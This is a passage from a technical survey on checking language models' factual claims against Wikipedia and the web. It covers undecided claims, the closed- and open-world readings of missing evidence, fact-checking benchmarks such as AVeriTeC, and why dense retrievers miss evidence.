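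Some of the claims that Wikipedia leaves undecided are true. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims from GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six undecided. A set of selected websites then supported five of those six. The same websites supported 57.6% of the claims about subjects that had no Wikipedia page but for which the websites had some usable evidence.

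By September, Saeed and Razniewski had become more careful in places. Their second *LLMPEDIA* paper describes the undecided claims as either little-known facts or plausible inventions and adds that "the evidence cannot tell" which. The data support this cautious reading, but later the paper again describes the claims as knowledge that outside evidence can't reach. It also warns that some of the subjects may not exist. The model chose its subjects by following its own links, so an invented name could receive an article, and that article's claims would be undecided because no page exists. The 43% of subjects without a page may therefore include some that no encyclopedia should cover.

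### Looking beyond the subject's page

Finding out whether undecided claims are true requires evidence from outside Wikipedia. In a small test of this kind, Min and colleagues randomly drew 30 unsupported claims about little-known people from ChatGPT's biographies and found support for three of them on the web. They counted people as little-known if their names occurred fewer than 1,000 times in Wikipedia and their pages had fewer than 1,000 views.

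Min and colleagues concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information available about people. If so, most unsupported claims about obscure people were wrong, which is the opposite of the LLMPEDIA reading. But 30 claims are too few to pin down the share of unsupported claims that the web confirms, which could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Wikipedia probably contradicted some of the 30, and the web was unlikely to confirm those. Everyone in the sample also had a Wikipedia page.

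ChatGPT was also a much weaker model than GPT-5-mini, and its accuracy seems to have depended heavily on how well known the person was. Human annotators found support for about 80% of its claims about the best-known people and 16% of those about the least known. Sparse Wikipedia pages can explain part of this drop, but judging by the web check, ChatGPT's own errors probably explain most of it.

A much larger comparison suggests Wikipedia pages leave out more. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the same model-written biographies twice with the same judge, first against ten web search results per claim and then against passages from the subject's Wikipedia page. The page supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results did, and nearly all the claims it supported also had support from the web.

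Meta's Llama-3.1-8B made about 28 claims per biography for the 489 people who had a Wikipedia page and whom every model wrote about. On average, the web supported 12 of these claims and the Wikipedia page supported 5.5. Since the two verdicts agreed 73% of the time, these averages imply that the web supported about three in ten of the claims that the page did not. Min and colleagues found that this share was one in ten.

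Several differences between the two studies could account for this. Amatya and colleagues included famous people, and a model is more likely to write true things about them that their pages omit. Amatya and colleagues' retriever matched words in windows of only 25 words, so it probably missed some evidence on the page, and their copy of Wikipedia dated from 2023. About 1.4 of the 12 web-supported claims had little to do with the person, and there is no reason for a biography page to include those. The two-fifths figure therefore reflects both facts missing from the pages and evidence the retriever missed, and the pages themselves would have supported more of the claims.

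Neither study shows what share of GPT-5-mini's undecided claims are true, but they do show that it isn't close to 0% or 100%. Amatya and colleagues' results suggest that a checker limited to the subject's Wikipedia page misses many true claims, even about people Wikipedia covers.

### Subjects that tests leave out

An encyclopedia that a model writes by following its own links may go further beyond Wikipedia's coverage than ordinary users do. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) instead took names from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They used one model to find proper nouns in the English messages and another to confirm them and remove ambiguous ones. For each remaining name, they collected the top ten Google results and discarded pages that were invalid or behind a paywall.

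This left 7,917 names, ranging from Nigeria and Hurricane Katrina to a podcast called Dentaverse. For 52% of them, the collected results included no Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Wikipedia covered science and history best, and newer or more specialised subjects less well.

The figure is close to the 43% in LLMPEDIA, although the two measure slightly different things. A Wikipedia page that Google ranked eleventh would count as missing, which makes 52% too high. But Zhao and colleagues also dropped every name that had no usable web page left, which makes it too low, because few of those names can have had a Wikipedia page. The figure also describes names rather than questions. If users ask about Nigeria far more often than about Dentaverse, Wikipedia has a page for the subject of more than half of their questions.

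Zhao and colleagues then asked 15 models to describe each subject and checked the answers against the collected pages. A description passed only if the evidence supported every claim in it. They published a comparison for eight of the models, and all eight, including two that could search the web, did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page. This result is a reason not to treat undecided claims as knowledge, because models also appear to make more mistakes on subjects that Wikipedia omits. But the web may hold less about those subjects too, so missing evidence could again partly explain the result.

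Most tests that check models' claims against Wikipedia use only subjects that have Wikipedia pages. This was true of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' first test and of the 500 further people on whom they compared a dozen models. *It's All Training* (2026) also describes an evaluation in which models answer questions about subjects drawn from 52,183 Wikipedia articles, and a judge checks each answer against the article that supplied the subject. When the evaluation compares two models, it drops any subject for which the article neither supported nor contradicted any claim by at least one of the models, which removes the cases where Wikipedia was least useful.

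Researchers who want to compare models have good reason to sample only subjects with Wikipedia pages. They need claims that the corpus can settle, and other subjects only add undecided verdicts. But the resulting score shows the checker's performance under the best conditions. In the random sample from LLMPEDIA, Wikipedia supported 68% of the claims about subjects with pages and about 39% of all the claims. A test restricted to subjects with pages would report only the 68%.

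Testing only on subjects with Wikipedia pages also makes the models look better, since people and places with pages tend to appear more often in training data. Min and colleagues reduced this effect by sampling evenly across five levels of fame and four world regions, but their sample still excluded people without pages.

### Uneven coverage and old copies

Wikipedia covers some groups and regions better than others. *LLMPEDIA* cites Wikipedia's own articles on its biases, which describe a tilt towards Western subjects, thin coverage of the Global South and a gender imbalance. It also cites GPTKB, a database of facts that researchers extracted from a language model's memory. About 57% of the subjects in GPTKB were absent from Wikipedia. Women were also better represented in GPTKB than in Wikipedia, possibly in part because developers try to reduce bias in their models.

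The single-topic encyclopedias in LLMPEDIA show some of the regional tilt. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 wrote about the American civil rights movement, 83% of its subjects had a page in English Wikipedia, and the judge left 17% of the claims about those subjects undecided. For Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, 70% had a page and 25% of the claims were undecided. With only two topics, we can't separate the effect of region from other differences, such as how obscure the model's chosen subjects were. But a checker that follows the missing-support rule would flag more true claims about Southeast Asia than about the United States, simply because fewer people have written pages about it.

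A corpus also goes out of date. Many checkers use a snapshot, a copy of Wikipedia saved on a particular date, so that results stay comparable between tests. *HoH* (2025) compares successive monthly snapshots and extracts the sentences whose facts have changed, producing pairs of outdated and current statements. A claim about an event after the snapshot usually ends up undecided. When a fact has changed since the snapshot, the old text can contradict a correct claim, so even a perfect judge will call that claim refuted and will pass a model that repeats the old fact.

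No study here measures how often this happens with Wikipedia snapshots, but benchmark questions give an idea of how quickly answers go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took questions whose answers can change over time from five popular benchmarks and looked up the current answers on the web. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date. One benchmark, published in 2023, still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India had overtaken it. The lookup also made some mistakes, and about 90% of a checked sample was correct.

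The highest figure came from BoolQ, a 2019 set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage of text. Jiang and colleagues used it to test how old passages affect a model's answers. Without the passages, the small model Qwen2.5-7B matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than it matched the dataset's stored answers. With the passages, it matched the stored answers 12.2 points more often than current facts. A fact-checker's judge is also supposed to follow its passages, so an old corpus can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

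Saeed and Razniewski fetched pages directly from Wikipedia, so outdated copies explain little of the share of claims left undecided. The drawback is that their results won't stay fixed, because, as they point out, a claim that is undecided today may be supported or refuted once somebody edits the page.

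## When does silence in the corpus show that a claim is false?

The checker in *LLMPEDIA* left a claim undecided whenever the subject's page didn't address it. Human readers sometimes treat an omission as evidence that a claim is false. If a long article on an actress lists her films and leaves out one that a model credits her with, most readers will conclude that she wasn't in it. But if the article doesn't mention her favourite dish, they won't conclude that a model's claim about it is false. Whether an omission counts as evidence matters most for facts that a model has invented entirely, because a corpus is least likely to contradict those.

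### Altered and invented facts

Suppose a model generates the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi was born on 12 June 1987. Any biography of Messi gives the correct date, 24 June, which rules out the other because a person has only one birthday. Now suppose the model generates the claim that Messi is famous for his "airplane kick". No biography contradicts this, because nobody had claimed it before. In the bound $kr$, the coverage $k$ is close to 1 for the wrong date and close to 0 for the invented kick.

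No encyclopedia could deny every false claim in advance, because there are too many. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) note in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* that Stephen Hawking studied at four institutions and not at thousands of others. A negative fact is worth recording only when it is surprising, such as that Hawking never won a Nobel Prize, and even then encyclopedias seldom state it. Wikidata has over 100 million entries but only about 20,600 statements that a property has no value, such as that Angela Merkel has no children.

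The Messi examples come from *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the errors in model-written text into six types. Students marked the errors in about 1,000 answers by ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. The researchers also trained a checker, FAVA, which takes an answer and five Wikipedia passages and marks each error in the answer with its type. The table gives FAVA's F1 for detecting whether a sentence contains each type of error.

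| Type of error | Example (reworded) | ChatGPT's text | Llama 2 70B's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Messi was born on 12 June 1987 | 54.5 | 57.3 |
| Wrong relation | Messi acquired Paris Saint-Germain | 25.0 | 34.5 |
| Contradicted sentence | Messi has never captained Argentina | 66.7 | 27.7 |
| Invented | Messi is famous for his airplane kick | 16.7 | 52.2 |
| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | 70.5 | 31.3 |
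| Unverifiable | Messi enjoys singing to his family | 35.3 | 43.4 |

The first three types contradict evidence on the web. An invented statement depends on something that the annotators could show doesn't exist. An unverifiable statement may be true, but the annotators didn't find enough evidence to decide. Depending on the model, the first three types made up 66% to 78% of the marked errors, and invented and unverifiable statements made up 16% to 24%.

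On ChatGPT's text, FAVA did worst on invented statements, as expected. On Llama's text, it apparently did better on them than on contradicted sentences. However, the F1 of 52.2 doesn't match the precision (39.6%) and recall (30.6%) that Mishra and colleagues report for the same test, which give an F1 of 34.5. Several recall figures for the rarer types are simple fractions such as one half and three quarters, which suggests that there were few test sentences. The scores by type are therefore only weak evidence that invented facts are harder to catch.

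A better comparison uses the same judge with and without retrieval. It shows that retrieval helped reliably with wrong entities, such as altered names and dates, but inconsistently with invented statements. When ChatGPT judged the answers with five retrieved passages instead of none, its F1 for wrong entities rose by 9 to 10 points on all three models' text. For invented statements, its F1 fell from 11.8 to 5.4 on ChatGPT's text but rose from 11.0 to 22.2 on the larger Llama's.

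Mishra and colleagues attribute FAVA's weakness on invented and unverifiable statements to its five-passage limit, since detecting these errors often requires searching many documents. If a larger search still found no mention of the airplane kick, that would be stronger evidence against it, but the search wouldn't turn up a document denying it.

FAVA's training may also have led it to treat missing support as stronger evidence of error than it is. GPT-4 created the training examples by inserting invented statements into texts based on Wikipedia passages, and the five passages given to FAVA always included the original. A statement missing from all five was therefore nearly always an inserted error. In real use, absence is much weaker evidence that a statement is false, because the retriever may miss the right passage or Wikipedia may omit the fact.

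### Two ways to read a gap

Database researchers have long had to decide whether to treat a statement missing from a database as false (the closed-world assumption) or unknown (the open-world assumption). Razniewski and colleagues illustrate both with a small database that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. Asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown". The closed-world answer happens to be right, but the same system would also wrongly answer "no" if asked whether she was a French citizen.

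The closed-world assumption suits a company's list of employees or a university's list of enrolled students, because everyone who belongs on the list has a record. Most large databases of general knowledge use the open-world assumption, because they can't list, for example, every American. The missing-support rule flags claims as if the corpus were closed, while the contradiction rule flags them as if it were open.

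But a strictly open-world reader could never answer "no" from a list of positive facts alone, even about Messi's birthday. The recorded date rules out 12 June only because we also know that each person has one birthday, so a single entry completes the list. Refuting an altered fact therefore already relies on a small closed-world inference, which is safe here because the property has only one value. It isn't safe for citizenship, as in the FEVER guidance on Shakira, because a person can be a citizen of more than one country.

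The middle position extends this to other properties by treating a source as complete on some matters and open on the rest. A simple version is the partial completeness assumption, under which a database that lists any value for a property lists them all. If it lists some of Hawking's awards, he won no others, but if it lists no hobbies, he may still have had some. In one study that Razniewski and colleagues describe, this rule made inferred negative statements 27% more accurate. It still fails for Curie, because only one of her citizenships is recorded and the rule would wrongly imply that she was not a French citizen.

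Sources sometimes indicate more directly whether a list is complete. The film database IMDb marks some cast lists as complete, and a stated total can serve the same purpose. If a biography gives Curie 37 awards and a database lists two, an award's absence from the database is almost no evidence that she didn't win it, whereas a list of 37 would rule out any other award. Researchers made a similar comparison using the number of children they extracted from text for 86,200 people in Wikidata. Wikidata named all the children of only 2.65% of them.

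Other researchers have predicted completeness from indirect signs, such as a long Wikipedia page or a list that has stopped changing. A combination of these signs predicted whether a list was complete with an F1 of at least 90% for all ten properties tested except spouses.

### Why single passages are not enough

Min and colleagues sometimes counted silence as evidence that a claim was false when they examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI. A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. They judged another seven to be wrong after reading the whole page, often because it lacked something that it should have mentioned if the claim were true. For instance, PerplexityAI wrote that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other.

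Another of the seven claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, which his page doesn't mention. This omission is much weaker evidence against the claim than the omission of Faye's role. Film pages usually list the cast, and if the claim about Faye were true, two pages would have had to leave out the role, although both could still omit an uncredited part. Biographies often omit donations, so the claim about Kang could easily be true.

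A checker that requires a contradicting sentence would have refuted 13 of these claims instead of 20. But treating missing facts as false also misled the human annotators. They mislabelled three of the 30 claims, typically because the subject's own page omitted a fact that Wikipedia gives elsewhere, as in Zamfir Arbore's case. The sample is too small to show how often this inference fails, but it seems to need care, given three mistakes against seven accepted inferences.

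How much silence should count depends on how likely the checker would be to find the claim if it were true. Let $f$ be the share of claims of some kind that are false, and suppose that the false ones are inventions on which the corpus has nothing. As before, $k'$ and $r'$ are coverage and recall for true claims. If a perfect judge finds nothing, the odds that the claim is false are

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{silence})}=\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{1-k'r'}.$$

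Here are some invented figures, with one claim in ten false:

| Claim | $k'$ | $r'$ | Chance that an unmentioned claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film role, whole page read | 0.98 | 1.0 | 85% |
| Film role, a few passages read | 0.98 | 0.8 | 34% |
| Donation, whole page read | 0.20 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Donation, a few passages read | 0.20 | 0.8 | 12% |

Retrieval errors barely affect the conclusion about the donation, because its absence from the page was already weak evidence. They remove most of the evidence against the film role claim. A retriever with 80% recall may be good enough to find support for most true claims, but it misses far too much for a failed search to show that no support exists.

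The judge also can't tell from a few passages what the rest of the page contains. A retriever returns its five best matches even when none of them is relevant, and a long filmography may span several passages, only some of which reach the judge. To infer anything from a missing title, the judge needs the whole list and some reason to think it is complete. Razniewski and colleagues studied programs that predict whether a text names every item of some kind, such as all of a person's children. These programs worked better on paragraphs than on single sentences, because lists often continue from one sentence to the next. Even so, their F1 was only 45% to 75%.

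*LLMPEDIA*'s judge may have left undecided some claims like Faye's role in *Cleopatra*, which Min and colleagues would have counted as wrong. A checker could identify some of these as false by assuming the corpus is complete only for certain properties, such as a well-known actor's major films, and by looking at the pages for both entities in the claim.

### How fact-checkers refute claims without counter-evidence

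Journalists face the same problem with false stories. In 2020 a claim spread that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, point out that before anyone had checked the story, no source would have said that making the vaccines wouldn't kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines depended on squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

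Glockner and colleagues argue that this is the normal case. They studied 100 false or mostly false claims from the fact-checking organisations PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that text-based checking couldn't handle, such as those involving doctored images. They sorted the other 75 by the main way the fact-checkers refuted them.

| Grounds for refuting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
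| Evidence undermines the claimant's source or reasoning | 35 |
| The claim comes from an unreliable source, such as a satirical article | 14 |
| No trusted evidence supports the claim | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

An automatic checker that searches for text contradicting the claim could refute at most the first 20. For 49 others, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. One claim put illiteracy among rural women in Morocco at 90%. No comparable statistics existed, and the fact-checkers rejected the claim because it relied on a ten-year-old document from the American aid agency USAID. They relied on silence alone for only five of the 75 claims.

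This creates a circular problem for automatic checkers. The shark claim doesn't mention squalene, so a search based on the claim's text wouldn't target it. Even if the search found a page on squalene, a checker could use that page to refute the claim only if it already had the information that the claim depends on squalene.

A language model that writes from memory usually gives no source, so checkers can't trace its claims back to one, which is the method fact-checkers used most often. But many of its mistakes are altered facts about well-documented subjects, which a corpus can contradict directly. Glockner and colleagues caution that their sample contains only claims that two English-language organisations chose to check, so their percentages don't apply to other kinds of false statement.

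### Benchmarks that contain the answer

Automatic checkers have done well on real misinformation even though counter-evidence is often missing. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to the many benchmarks that include the fact-checkers' own articles, or text repeating their conclusions, as evidence. In six of the 16 datasets they surveyed, researchers had generated or reworded the false claims, which ensured that counter-evidence existed. The other ten used real misinformation, but none had evidence that was both sufficient to settle the claims and free of fact-checkers' conclusions.

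Researchers examined MultiFC, a dataset that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google search results. An automatic search for telltale web addresses and phrases found leaked evidence for 69.7% of its 16,244 false or misleading claims. The researchers then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32 of them. Only five of the other 68 had any evidence against the claim.

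Leaks also inflated accuracy. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google language model, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the claims and search results in MultiFC. It was right 59.3% of the time when the evidence included a detected leak and 25.9% when it didn't. Without the claims, it still scored 59.2% on the leaked cases, so it was probably relying on the published verdicts instead of comparing claims with evidence.

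Glockner and colleagues accept that published fact-checks are useful evidence when an old falsehood resurfaces. They object only to using fact-checks to measure performance on new claims.

AVeriTeC, the dataset of real claims introduced earlier, is a more direct reply. Its evidence had to be available before the claim was made, and a second annotator had to reach the same verdict from that evidence alone. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a new test set of 1,000 claims from 2024. Annotators labelled only 4.2% of them as lacking enough evidence, which suggests evidence against real misinformation exists more often than the shark example implies.

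This only partly answers the objection. The annotators could consult the fact-checkers' articles to decide what to look for, and the organisers dropped claims on which annotators still disagreed after two rounds. In a test on 20 claims, searching with only the claim found complete evidence for six, while searching with questions written by annotators found it for 16. Much of the evidence therefore exists but is hard to find without knowing which questions to ask.

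Leaks can also come from a checker's training data. Qwen3, the model teams used most in the 2025 competition, probably trained on text from as late as March 2025. Its training data may therefore include published verdicts on the test claims, even though the organisers kept them out of the search results.

### Undecided claims in the AVeriTeC competition

Seven teams entered that competition. Their systems had to run on a single graphics processor, use only openly available models and take no more than a minute per claim on average. A correct verdict counted only if the system had also retrieved more than half of the facts in the gold evidence. The winner scored 33%. The winner of the first competition had scored 63% (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*), but that competition measured evidence differently and did not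 have the limits on hardware.

| Correct label | Share of claims | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22.2% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Refuted | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Not enough evidence | 4.2% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 1.7% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Four of the seven teams scored zero on claims that lacked enough evidence. The best score, 0.10, amounts to about four of the 42 claims. Scores were low partly because the label is so rare that a system gains more by guessing "refuted" when in doubt, and some teams never predicted the rarer labels. The scoring also makes these claims harder, because a system must recover most of the facts the annotators recorded, even though those facts don't settle the claim.

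But the scoring can't explain everything. Akhtar and colleagues report that when people read the retrieved evidence and found it insufficient, the systems had still called the claim supported or refuted about 70% of the time. These were small models from 2025, so stronger models may recognise insufficient evidence more often.

Two teams handled missing evidence in opposite ways. EFC's system used the similarity between embeddings to predict that evidence was insufficient or conflicting, without using a language model. It was the fastest system, at seven seconds per claim, but scored zero on both labels. When FZIGOT's system found insufficient evidence, it wrote new questions and searched again, up to a fixed number of times. It scored 0.07 on these claims, the second-best result.

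## Why do retrievers miss evidence, and does training them for fact-checking help?

A second search like FZIGOT's can help only when the evidence exists and the first search missed it. Searches often miss evidence because the passage that settles a claim may be worded quite differently from the claim.

### Causes of a miss

Rare names are hard for both kinds of retriever. BM25 gives a rare name a high weight but needs the same spelling, so the newspaper name *Romanul* in a claim may not match *Românul* in a passage. A dense encoder builds its embedding of the name from fragments that may have been rare in its training data, and can place an obscure Romanian journalist close to many other Romanian journalists.

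How often this happens in fact-checking is uncertain. PerplexityAI could search the web, yet Min and colleagues found that its score fell by half as the people it wrote about became more obscure. Earlier studies of short questions had found that search made accuracy fairly independent of how famous the subject was. But the web also holds less about obscure people, so the drop reflects thin coverage as well as poor retrieval.

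When two people share a name, the retriever can return a passage about the wrong one, which may be worse than returning nothing. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley written by a Llama 2 model. The biography described a swimmer born in 1936 and said he died in 1970 at Stanford University Hospital. The swimmer actually died in 2022. The man who died in 1970 was another Dick Hanley, a football coach born in 1894. When a checker splits the biography into separate claims, "Dick Hanley died on December 16, 1970" closely matches the coach's page, and even a careful judge will call it supported. The swimmer's page contradicts the claim but would probably rank lower in the search results.

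Searching only the subject's page, as Min and colleagues did, avoids this if the checker has identified which Dick Hanley the answer is about. Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore identifies the person from the answer. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia entry that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that entry. A biography of the explorer John Hemming that mixed in facts about two namesakes scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

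Other claims depend on facts in several passages. In one example from Usmanova and colleagues, a checker needed two Wikipedia passages to confirm that the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the global average. The retriever returned only one, and the judge left the true claim undecided. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts and found that in 21, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. They explain that a checker often has to read the entire page, for example to establish that an actor did not appear in a film.

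Evidence can also be indirect. One claim in AVeriTeC raised the question of whether REGN-COV2, a COVID-19 treatment, involved human fetal tissue. In *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking*, Sriram, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched for passages on how the treatment was developed. The top passage from Contriever, a general-purpose dense retriever, was on topic but didn't help with the verdict. A better passage explained that the developers had used mice.

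Such cases are common in AVeriTeC. Sriram and colleagues measured word overlap with the query on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.25 for the top passage from a web search, but only 0.11 for the closest passage from the article that human annotators had used. A retriever that ranks passages by similarity to the query will tend to rank the annotators' article too low.

In *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking*, Russo, Menini and colleagues (2024) found that retrieval was much easier when the corpus restated the claim. They tested e5-mistral-7b-instruct, a dense retriever built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. When the corpus contained published fact-checks, the top ten passages included one from the right article for 100% of plainly worded claims. The share fell to 68% when the corpus contained only the sources the fact-checkers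 had cited.

Informal wording makes matching even harder. With the fact-checks in the corpus, word matching succeeded for 96% of the plainly worded claims but 86% of the same claims written as social-media posts. When a language model first reduced each post to its main factual statement, word matching succeeded for 91%. Claims extracted from a chatbot's answer are usually plain already, so this problem should matter less for them.

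Finally, a false claim makes a misleading query because the retriever also matches the false part. PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia lists him as the "IL Pitcher of the Week". In a search of all of Wikipedia, pages about the annual award could easily outrank the sentence that refutes the claim, because they share the words "International League" and "Year" with the claim.

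One remedy is to search with something other than the claim. In *SANCTUARY*, Dharamvaram and Hakak (2025) describe a system that does this and came third in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. A language model guesses the verdict from memory, then writes questions and imaginary passages that might settle the claim, and the retriever uses these as queries. They can supply words that the claim lacks. But if the model wrongly guesses that a false claim is true, its imaginary passages will probably repeat the error. This is most likely for obscure subjects, which models have learned least about.

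### What a single embedding cannot represent

Dense retrievers also have a geometric limit on which sets of passages they can return together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) derive this limit in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* for systems that turn each text into a single list of numbers.

Suppose the list for each text has only two numbers. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so we can draw every text as a point on a circle, and the retriever returns the two passages nearest to the claim. If four passages lie around the circle in the order A, B, C, D, the two nearest to any claim are always neighbours. The retriever can therefore return A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A, but never A and C or B and D. If a claim needs both A and C, the retriever will miss at least one of them. Rearranging the passages can make A and C neighbours, but the retriever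 still can't return two of the six possible pairs.

A third number removes the problem for four passages. The points lie on a sphere, and if the passages sit at the corners of a regular triangular pyramid, each of the six pairs has a query that retrieves it. But more passages create more combinations, so the list of numbers has to grow.

Weller and colleagues give a lower bound on its length. Suppose a corpus has $n$ passages and the retriever must be able to return any set of $k$ of them, scoring each at least $2\gamma$ above every other passage. The number of dimensions $d$, which is the length of the list, must then satisfy

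$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

In the proof, each set of $k$ passages needs its own query, and the required gap in scores forces any two of these queries to lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere, and the limit grows with the number of dimensions.

Embedding models easily meet this bound in typical fact-checking. With ten million passages and $\gamma=0.1$, a model needs at least 14 dimensions to return any pair of passages and 61 to return any ten, and the models in the study had between 1,024 and 4,096. The bound becomes a problem only for much larger sets. For example, returning any 1,000 passages would take at least 4,257 dimensions.

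Retrievers need more dimensions than that in practice. To find the best that any encoder could do, Weller and colleagues used no text and adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the test. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions can represent every pair among about four million passages, and 4,096 every pair among about 250 million. Wikipedia can contain about 20 million passages, depending on how it is split, so a 1,024-dimensional retriever probably can't return every possible pair. But it doesn't need to, because very few pairs of Wikipedia passages would settle a claim together.

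Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists things an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Two people match each query. The embedding models' top 100 results included at most about 20% of the matching documents. In a smaller version with only 46 documents, the best model's top two results included fewer than 60% of the matches.

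The geometric limit can't explain that second result, because 12 dimensions are enough in principle for 46 documents. Weller and colleagues accept that the models must have other weaknesses. Training one model on similar examples raised its recall in the top ten only from near zero to at most 2.8%. It did learn the task when trained on the test queries, which shows that a score can be misleading when a model has already seen the test.

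Word matching scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because the query and the document used the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and a Qwen3 embedding model's by 39%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given all 46 original documents and the queries together. A reranker can therefore avoid this weakness, but only for passages that an earlier search has found.

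### Why FActScore's retrievers looked the same

Min and colleagues' checker performed about equally well with BM25 and with dense retrievers of two sizes. On InstructGPT's biographies, its F1 was 78.5 with BM25, 78.9 with GTR, their usual dense retriever, and 79.2 with a larger version of GTR. They concluded that the checker isn't sensitive to the choice of retriever.

That conclusion depends on how little text the retrievers had to search. A page of up to 1,280 tokens has at most five passages of 256 tokens, so any retriever that returns five passages returns all of them. On a page with ten passages, five chosen at random would include any given passage half the time. In a corpus of 20 million passages, the chance would be one in four million.

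Searching only one page also removes several causes of misses. The retriever doesn't need to recognise a rare name or tell namesakes apart, and a false claim can't lead it to a page about something else. The main remaining cause is evidence spread over the page, which none of the three retrievers handles well. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a checker that searches all of Wikipedia, as Pavlíček and colleagues' checker does in one experiment, and none about fine-tuning.

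### Training a retriever on fact-checks

Sriram and colleagues tested fine-tuning directly. They trained Contriever, a small model with 110 million parameters, on the questions that AVeriTeC's annotators had written for each claim. The resulting model is the Contrastive Fact-Checking Reranker (CFR). Its query is a claim followed by one of the questions written for that claim.

For each question, they collected passages of 200 tokens from the results of a Bing search and from the article that the annotators had used. Training then needs examples of useful and unhelpful passages, and they tried three ways of choosing them:

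- passages from the annotators' article counted as useful, and other passages that BM25 ranked highly counted as unhelpful;
- GPT-4 decided whether each passage helped to answer the question;
- GPT-4 answered the question from each passage alone, and a scoring model compared its answer with the annotators'. A passage counted as useful if the answers agreed closely and unhelpful if they clearly differed.

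CFR combines GPT-4's decisions, including decisions about the annotators' article, with the useful passages from the comparison of answers. Its training set covers 1,229 questions, with about six useful and eight unhelpful passages for each. Training adjusts the encoder to increase

$$\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^-)/\tau}},$$

where $q$ is the query, $d^+$ a useful passage and each $d^-$ an unhelpful one. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction approaches 1 when the useful passage is much closer to the query than the others. Because the unhelpful passages also share many words with the query, the encoder can't succeed by matching the topic alone.

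The table compares CFR with three retrievers not trained on fact-checks. One is Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search questions. "Relevant" is the share of cases in which GPT-4 rated the top passage relevant, and "correct" is the share of correct verdicts. Each dataset contributed 200 test cases. ClaimDecomp contains political claims that annotators broke into questions.

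| Retriever | AVeriTeC: relevant / correct | ClaimDecomp: relevant / correct | FEVER: relevant / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47% / 48% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 55% |
| Contriever | 54% / 54% | 32% / 32% | 49% / 58% |
| Contriever with MS MARCO | 55% / 59% | 31% / 34% | 52% / 61% |
| CFR | 62% / 60% | 32% / 34% | 57% / 63% |

CFR raised the share of correct verdicts over plain Contriever by six points on AVeriTeC and five on FEVER. But a version of Contriever trained on ordinary web searches came within two points of CFR on all three datasets, a difference of at most four test cases. Most of the improvement in verdicts therefore seems to come from learning the general skill of matching questions with useful passages, with little added by fact-checking data.

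CFR leads more clearly in the relevance of its top passage, by seven points on AVeriTeC and five on FEVER. But this measure favours CFR, because GPT-4 judged relevance with the same prompt that produced many of CFR's training labels. On HotpotQA, whose questions each need several documents, CFR's top passage was relevant in 32% of cases, compared with 31% for the MS MARCO version and 27% for plain Contriever.

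Sriram and colleagues also tested indirect evidence on its own. For each of 200 questions, GPT-4 wrote one passage that implied the answer and five that didn't contain it. Each retriever's score was the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the right passage, so always ranking it first would score 1 and always ranking it second would score 0.5. BM25 scored 0.49, Contriever 0.68, the MS MARCO version 0.75 and CFR 0.79. CFR seems better at finding indirect evidence, although general training again accounts for most of the gain over Contriever.

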